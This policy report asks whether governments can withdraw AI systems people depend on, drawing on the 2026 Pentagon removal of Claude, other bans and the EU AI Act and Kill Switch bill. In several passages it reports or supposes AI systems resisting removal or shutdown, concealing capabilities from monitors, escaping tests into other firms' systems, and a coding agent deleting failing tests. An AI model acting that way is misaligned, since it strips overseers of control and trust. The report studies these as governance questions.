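Most of this reasoning would apply equally to a payroll system or a large bank. Some writers on AI risk think AI could make dependence much deeper, because people may hand over decisions as well as tasks.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two futures in *What failure looks like* (2019). In one, AI systems become very good at achieving whatever people can measure, which differs from what people want, and humans gradually lose the ability to steer society. In the other, some systems seek influence, and military leaders might give an order and find it ignored. Christiano expected people to solve these problems well enough to avoid catastrophe, and was describing what might happen if they failed.

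On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave three reasons why people might be unable to reverse such delegation once they had handed their work to, say, 100 billion AI workers. There would be no other way to get the work done, the AI workers could clearly stop anyone who tried to remove them, and almost all the "people" active in the world (the quotation marks are his) would oppose the attempt. Only the second reason requires AI systems that can resist human control. The lack of alternatives is an extreme case of a long replacement time, and the general opposition resembles the pressure Lindblom described, with AI systems now among those exerting it.

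Carl Shulman, replying to the 2019 post, doubted that such a half-controlled world would last. He argued that if people had fairly trustworthy AI, they would use it to improve the rest and undo much of the damage. If they had already lost the power to reverse things, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the time when people could still act might look brief to an onlooker. If so, institutions would have to make sure they could withdraw AI systems well before they came to depend on those systems so heavily.

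Institutions would need more than legal authority and a switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists six factors that affect whether people can intervene in practice:

- whether they can locate the process that causes the danger
- whether they can observe what it is doing
- whether someone has effective authority to act
- whether they can isolate or interrupt it
- how far important functions depend on it
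- whether an independent fallback is available

The list has no formula for combining the factors, so readers cannot use it to work out how much of one would make up for a lack of another. It does add to the withdrawal model, which assumes that an authority already knows what to withdraw. If several companies' systems pass work to one another, switching off one may leave the dangerous process running. Extra copies of a system can keep a service going during a shutdown, but they can also make a hazardous process harder to stop. A bank with a second AI supplier has a useful fallback only if the second model does not share the first one's fault.

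The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a more extreme form of this difficulty in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story of a "production web", competing technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that use it outperform those that do not, and eventually largely automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade mainly with one another. Their goods are so cheap that it is hard to make a legal case against them, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. By the time people want to stop the companies, they depend on them for basic needs. In one version, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them to survive.

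Critch argues that competitive pressure would lead to this outcome whichever companies took each step, so shutting down one AI system or company would not prevent it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, therefore looks at the structure of the whole market, including whether there are monopolies or unions and whether the industry is likely to capture its regulators.

In terms of the withdrawal model, a single company in Critch's story could be removed with little disruption if a rival could quickly take over its role, but the same replacement would mean that removing it prevented little harm. Only an order covering the whole market would help, and that would cause enormous disruption. The story ends in human extinction, which requires the further assumption that the companies pursue production against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. A company whose AI served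 its owners faithfully might compete just as well. The enforcement problem would exist either way, since customers can depend just as heavily on a well-behaved company.

### Institutions that need people less

All these arguments assume an authority that wants to protect the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question whether it would keep wanting to. They argue that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human work and thought, it could weaken explicit forms of control, such as voting and consumer choice. The conference version, *Position*, also describes a less visible form of control, which is that institutions often serve people's interests partly because they need people to function.

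*Literature Review*, a set of reading notes on the paper, uses the state as an example. Historically, governments invested in education and civil rights because they needed soldiers and the tax revenue that skilled workers generated. A government that ran its offices and security forces with AI would have less need to make concessions to its citizens.

This could change how an authority applies the withdrawal model. Suppose the authority gave harm to citizens half its former weight but still counted the disruption in full, because its own offices would suffer. The $2 billion of expected harm would count as $1 billion, and the authority would withdraw a system only if replacing it took at most 20 days, rather than 40. The historical argument has limits, though. Many governments needed workers and soldiers for centuries without giving them a vote, so a state's need for people has never been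 enough to secure their rights.

Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out how societies react. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse, give little attention to organised resistance, and assume that security forces strengthened by AI could contain a revolt. His counterexamples include the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and recent strikes in which writers demanded rules on AI use. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions for regulating companies and protecting workers.

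These objections are strong arguments against the idea that society would drift into disempowerment without resistance, but they do less to show that people would regain control. Jedlička acknowledges that early machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Protest can make a system politically difficult to keep, but it does not by itself provide a replacement, as opponents of Palantir's NHS contract found.

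## What happened when governments ordered a system in use withdrawn?

Governments have sometimes ordered people to stop using a system before a replacement was ready. Such orders are natural experiments that allow a comparison of what happened with and without the system. The most complete case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026. The American export controls of June 2026 and Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023 affected people who depended much less on the product. Two American laws against Chinese network equipment and the video app TikTok did not concern general AI systems, but they have a longer record.

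### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin found that these limits were purely contractual in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

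In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit on the use of its AI model, Claude, and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

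Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, thought Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. He said its leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. He also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable the model during a war, and complained that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In November 2026, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prevented battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two restrictions in Lin's account are narrower.

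On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats rest on opposite assumptions about whether the military can do without Claude. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors, and in the end he chose exclusion.

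Amodei publicly refused the terms on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

There is little sign that Anthropic was exploiting the Pentagon's dependence, although Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over the military. Anthropic offered to make it easier for the Pentagon to leave, which a developer exploiting that dependence would normally make harder. It did hold out for its own terms, but a supplier can do that even when nobody depends on it.

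### Seven months to remove Claude

Trump's order reached civilian and military users of the developer's products on the same day. Many civilian agencies acted within about a week. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. At the Department of Health and Human Services, managers told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". After the order, the department was evidently still finding out what relied on Claude.

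The Pentagon took about seven months. Its deeper dependence probably explains part of the difference from civilian agencies, but so does its longer deadline, because an organisation given six months has little reason to finish in a week. A fairer comparison would need civilian agencies that also had six months.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. The order also applied to contractors' work for the Pentagon. CBS News reported that the order allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative. Such exemptions limit disruption, but they also allow continued use of a system in the work that most depends on it. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many exemptions it granted.

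Many users did not want to give Claude up. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. These accounts come mostly from anonymous people who considered Claude the best tool available, so they may exaggerate the difficulty. But the bet on a settlement shows that an order is less effective when people do not expect it to last, because they have less reason to prepare.

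Claude was hardest to remove where other software relied on it. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir operates, is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence such as satellite images and drone footage. It passed this material to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Developers had also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. Palantir therefore had to replace the model and rebuild parts of its own software. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

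Most of the work moved faster than that. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 10 September Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved. It is not clear whether Saunders's estimate was too pessimistic for most systems or the Pentagon shortened its usual checks. If it shortened them, the hurried replacements may bring new risks.

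Accounts conflict about the last few weeks. Michael said all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But in a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished, people familiar with the matter said the military was still using Claude around the end of September, including in operations against Iran. Several described it as embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in presenting the migration as a success, and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous and may have known only parts of a very large organisation.

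On 5 October, the Pentagon told the BBC, in answer to its questions, that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The statement came 39 days after the six months from Trump's order ended and 34 days after the deadline in the March memo. The Pentagon gave the BBC no reason for the delay. The statement may also have been too broad. When CNBC asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not using it for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses.

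In terms of the disruption cost, the Pentagon had about six months' warning (*N*) and needed a little over seven months to arrange a substitute (*T*), so meeting the deadline would have left it without Claude's help for more than a month. It missed the deadline and kept using Claude, so the case provides no measure of the monthly loss *c*. An immediate ban could have left a gap of up to seven months during a war, which Trump's six-month allowance avoided.

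There is little evidence of how much the withdrawal harmed the Pentagon. One official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the model itself. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models. He also said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

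Anthropic's losses are also uncertain, and the estimates come from the company. It told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports the company's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions in lost business. Yet Anthropic kept its two limits, and in November it went public at a value of almost $2 trillion.

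The Pentagon carried out its threat but still did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic. The company could apparently bear the loss, and it maintained that dropping the limits would weaken the purpose its founders set it up for.

The Pentagon was also an unusual enforcer because it was the customer. It could decide how much disruption to its own work to accept, whereas a regulator that withdraws a system imposes most of the disruption on other people. The Pentagon objected that the developer restricted the system too much. The case is therefore good evidence that a large institution can replace one developer's system within months if competitors are available, but much weaker evidence that a government would withdraw a useful system because it was dangerous.

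### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Challenges under section 4713 go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

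On 26 March Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic and the designation under section 3252, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under section 4713. The court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude, while civilian agencies could return to it. The Pentagon reaffirmed its designation on 3 June (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

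Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, the day the six months ended. By then the government had accepted that Anthropic could not get into a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press.

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. She doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." News outlets also reported in April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws.

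On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates its product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

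The two laws are worded differently, which explains much of the disagreement, and the D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The two courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. majority found no causal connection and attributed the designation to the failed negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

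The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer worries about how far the D.C. Circuit's reading could extend. It asks whether a cloud provider would become a supply chain risk by warning that it would cut off a government that did not pay its bills. Developers of general AI systems commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the reading could also cover the companies that replaced Anthropic. Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description fits those companies' models equally well.

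If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude a system because of how the developer trained its core, without having to prove malice. This strong power may discourage the safeguards that other regulators want. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

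Section 4713 also covers only what the government and its contractors use, so it falls well short of the general shutdown powers that some lawmakers have proposed. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and many do. On 27 October Anthropic announced a 40 percent discount for American public bodies. It says weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, though Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified the company's figures. The withdrawal order at first covered every federal agency but ended mainly as an exclusion from military work.

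On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). There was no news of a decision or a settlement by early December.

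### An export order that reached everyone

The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 involved the same developer but used a different power, export controls, which governments use to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. American rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses may not be enough to comply. A company that sells AI over the internet may know a customer's location and bank card details but not their nationality. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target.

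The Commerce Department reportedly imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. A developer that already verified its customers' nationality could have complied more precisely, but it would have had to collect a lot of personal information before anyone knew such an order was coming.

The order took effect much faster than the one at the Pentagon, partly because Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 centrally. The Pentagon had its own installed copies of Claude, which Anthropic could not shut down, so removing them took the cooperation of many officials and contractors. A government can withdraw a centrally hosted system by giving an order to one company, which makes the law easier to enforce but also means that one order can cut off every customer.

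The case is a weak test of dependence because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Most customers could return to the model they had used the week before, so *T* in the withdrawal model was close to zero for them. Withdrawing the older models too would have been a much harder test.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy had imposed a similar suspension three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. It restored the service on 28 April after telling people more about how it used their data, giving them a way to object, and adding an age check.

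The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to estimate what losing ChatGPT did to programmers' output. Their 2023 working paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, covered more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in Italy) − (change in the other countries)

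Suppose Italian programmers' output fell from 10 units a day to 5 after the ban, while output elsewhere fell from 10 to 8 because of a holiday that Italy shared. The estimated effect of the ban would be a loss of 3 units, because the holiday explains the other 2. The method assumes that without the ban, output in Italy would have changed as it did elsewhere. A holiday or internet outage in Italy alone could therefore distort the result, especially if the comparison covers only a few days.

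Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. To study Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, they compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble Italy before the ban. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose significantly. They concluded that users adapted quickly but lost working time doing so.

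Their 2024 version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reported considerably different results. It used daily data on the quality as well as the quantity of code written by more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive on more routine tasks.

The early estimate of a halving is therefore a poor guide to how much would be lost by withdrawing AI. Less experienced programmers appear to have gained from the ban in the short term. They may have been spending more time trying out ChatGPT or correcting its code than it saved them, though the reason can't be determined from the data. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and programmers still had the skills they had used before it. A similar ban today would affect people who have worked with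 coding agents for much longer, so neither version gives a usable value for *c*.

The Garante's order led OpenAI to stop the service in Italy within a day and make changes within a month to restore it. The threat to continue the ban was credible because doing so would have done Italy little harm. Individual users could get round the block with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, but a hospital or bank could hardly run its daily work that way without breaking its own rules.

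### Huawei, ZTE and TikTok

Smaller American telephone and internet companies, many of them rural, could not afford to replace equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE that officials considered a security threat. Congress passed a law in March 2020 to help them remove it, and in December 2020 set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse them. By 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which runs the reimbursement programme, put the cost at about $4.98 billion and could cover only around 40 percent of the companies' approved claims.

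Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost five years after passing the law. Each company was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment, but the commission granted repeated extensions, and work was still under way in 2025. Meanwhile, the equipment that the US government considered dangerous stayed in use. Some companies warned that without more money they would have to shut down parts of their networks, which would have left customers in remote areas with few alternatives.

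An AI model is easier to replace than a radio mast because it can be changed without physical work on a tower, but the financial problem could still recur. A ministry that orders hospitals to replace an AI system without paying for the new software, testing and training should expect delays, even if every hospital agrees with the order.

TikTok's users had alternatives, but the US government still did not enforce its law against the app. In April 2024 Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok risked fines of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day and returned when President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement.

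Trump delayed enforcement of the TikTok law by executive order and extended the delay several times. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until February 2025, when the Justice Department assured them that they would not face penalties. The deal closed in January 2026, about a year late, and gave control of the American business to a new joint venture in which ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

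TikTok survived even though Congress, the courts and the wording of the law all supported withdrawal. About 170 million Americans used it, and many small businesses advertised on it. Trump would have lost support by disappointing them, even though rival video apps could have taken over most of TikTok's functions. A popular system can therefore escape withdrawal without being indispensable. The threat of withdrawal eventually led to a change of ownership, but critics doubt that the deal ended ByteDance's influence over the recommendation algorithm, one of Congress's main concerns.

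### The five cases compared

| Case | Legal instrument | Timetable | Who complied | Cost and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Presidential order; sections 3252 and 4713 | Six months; use ended 39 days late | Many civilian agencies within about a week; the Pentagon after about seven months | No official total; Anthropic claims billions in lost business and kept its limits |
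| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Export controls | Immediate; lifted after 18 days | Anthropic, by disabling both models for everyone | Probably small, since older models stayed available |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection order | Immediate; service back after four weeks | OpenAI; some users got round the block | Estimates changed between versions of the study; OpenAI changed its practices |
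| Huawei and ZTE equipment, from 2020 | Act of Congress with reimbursement | One year per company, with repeated extensions | Smaller network companies, slowly | About $5 billion; full funding came after almost five years |
| TikTok, 2024–2026 | Act of Congress | Deadline of nine months; deal about a year late | App stores, for less than a month | Offline for less than a day; ByteDance kept a minority stake |

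Withdrawal was quick where people could return to an earlier product or to their own skills, and slow where they first had to rebuild, certify or pay for a replacement. TikTok was the exception, because its political popularity protected it even though substitutes existed. In all five cases the government had a legal basis for acting, although a court later struck down part of the Pentagon's. The government also had identifiable companies it could give orders to in every case. It would lose that advantage if thousands of users already held a model's open weights, which was not true in any of these cases.

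The sample probably makes governments look more capable of withdrawing a system than they are, because it contains only orders they decided to issue. If officials expect a withdrawal to be too disruptive, they may never order it, and the case will not appear in the table. The British ministers who kept Palantir's NHS platform made such a decision in public, but others may be recorded only in internal memos. The cases of greatest dependence are therefore the most likely to be missing.

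## Can laws reach the model itself and order it switched off?

The officials in these cases often used laws written for other problems, such as procurement, exports and data protection. Newer legislation deals with AI models directly. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, have a model taken off the market. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut one down.

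### How a rule takes hold of a model

A model cannot own money or appear in court, so a law about models in practice places duties on the companies that train them or offer them to others. A threshold determines which models and companies the law covers. Those companies must take certain precautions and report serious incidents, and an authority can fine them if they don't. Some laws also allow an authority to restrict or recall the model.

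Most thresholds are based on computing power, money or both. Before starting a training run, developers know roughly how many calculations it will need, and models trained with more computing have generally been more capable. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a crude measure, because a better training method can produce an equally dangerous model with less computing. The Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold.

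The Kill Switch Act would instead cover systems whose training needed more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the EU's threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, while $100 million would buy about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rent halved, the Act's threshold would rise to about 14 × 10²⁵ operations, while the EU's would stay the same and more developers could afford to cross it.

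Revenue thresholds spare universities and start-ups, but they can also leave out a powerful model that its developer uses only internally.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

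- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. According to the Commission, most of these developers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet their duties. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk rules.

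The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also covers products that customers already have, so only a recall would end a hospital's use of a model already in service.

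Before taking any of these measures, the Commission can hold talks with the developer and make the developer's promises binding. The measures must be "necessary and appropriate", so the Commission can consider the disruption that a recall would cause, and a developer can argue in court that a recall would do too much damage. The chapter on general-purpose models places duties on developers but does not require their customers to keep a fallback. The Commission could therefore have a clear power to recall a model but find the disruption unacceptable whenever it considered doing so.

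Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Suppose a developer turns over $65 billion a year and earns a fifth of it in the EU. Its maximum fine would be $1.95 billion, while obeying a recall of all its models could cost it $13 billion a year in European sales. On those numbers, a single fine would cost less than obeying. However, a developer that refused could expect further fines, and few European banks would keep using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market.

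The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army came to depend on a model as the Pentagon did on Claude, Article 93 would be of little help in removing it.

### What the Commission has enforced so far

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some of the world's most advanced developers had to explain how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. The Office sent separate questions to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, asking about the missing summaries and about copyright.

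The commissioner Henna Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that all the leading developers had answered the safety questions, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

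Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. A duty to report incidents cannot help much with incidents a developer hasn't noticed.

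Some news reports described the requests as an investigation, but Virkkunen called them a first step that an investigation might follow. By early December the Commission had announced no restriction, recall or fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Four months is a short time to build a case that would survive in court, so the lack of action is weak evidence that the Commission is unwilling to act. A group of campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, has urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to removal from the market. Uuk reports that the group also wants the EU to be able to check developers' claims for itself.

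That would require staff. Earlier in 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

### California and New York

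American states have adopted lighter duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the fullest duties, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Neither law lets the state order a dangerous model shut down.

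In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Congress may replace some of the state rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now reworking it to override only weaker state laws.

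### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to use it.

The bill covers a company if its system passes the $100 million computing threshold, it offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. The secretary would update these definitions every year, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A "covered incident" is any of four things that happen outside testing:

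- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

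The last category is very broad because it requires no actual harm. A coding agent told to fix a program might delete the tests it fails, and that could count as pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of learning about it, so officials could receive thousands of trivial reports unless their rules narrowed the definition.

The planned controls range from slowing a system down to shutting it down completely, and include restricting users and disabling one capability. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which officials would then check. The company would carry out the order itself because the bill gives the government no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

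A shutdown order works for a centrally hosted model. It is harder to enforce on copies that customers run on their own networks, such as the Claude models at the Pentagon, which Anthropic could not reach. Officials could require a remote off switch for such copies, but the developer could then disable a model in wartime, which the Pentagon's negotiator said he feared.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and asking would not suspend it. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill does not stop the court from suspending an order while it hears the case, but the same court refused Anthropic a similar suspension in April.

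| Law | Whom it covers | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None |
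| New York, from 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies with systems above $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency provisions | Emergency order |

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but Trump will still be president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation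 In The New Congress*, 2026).

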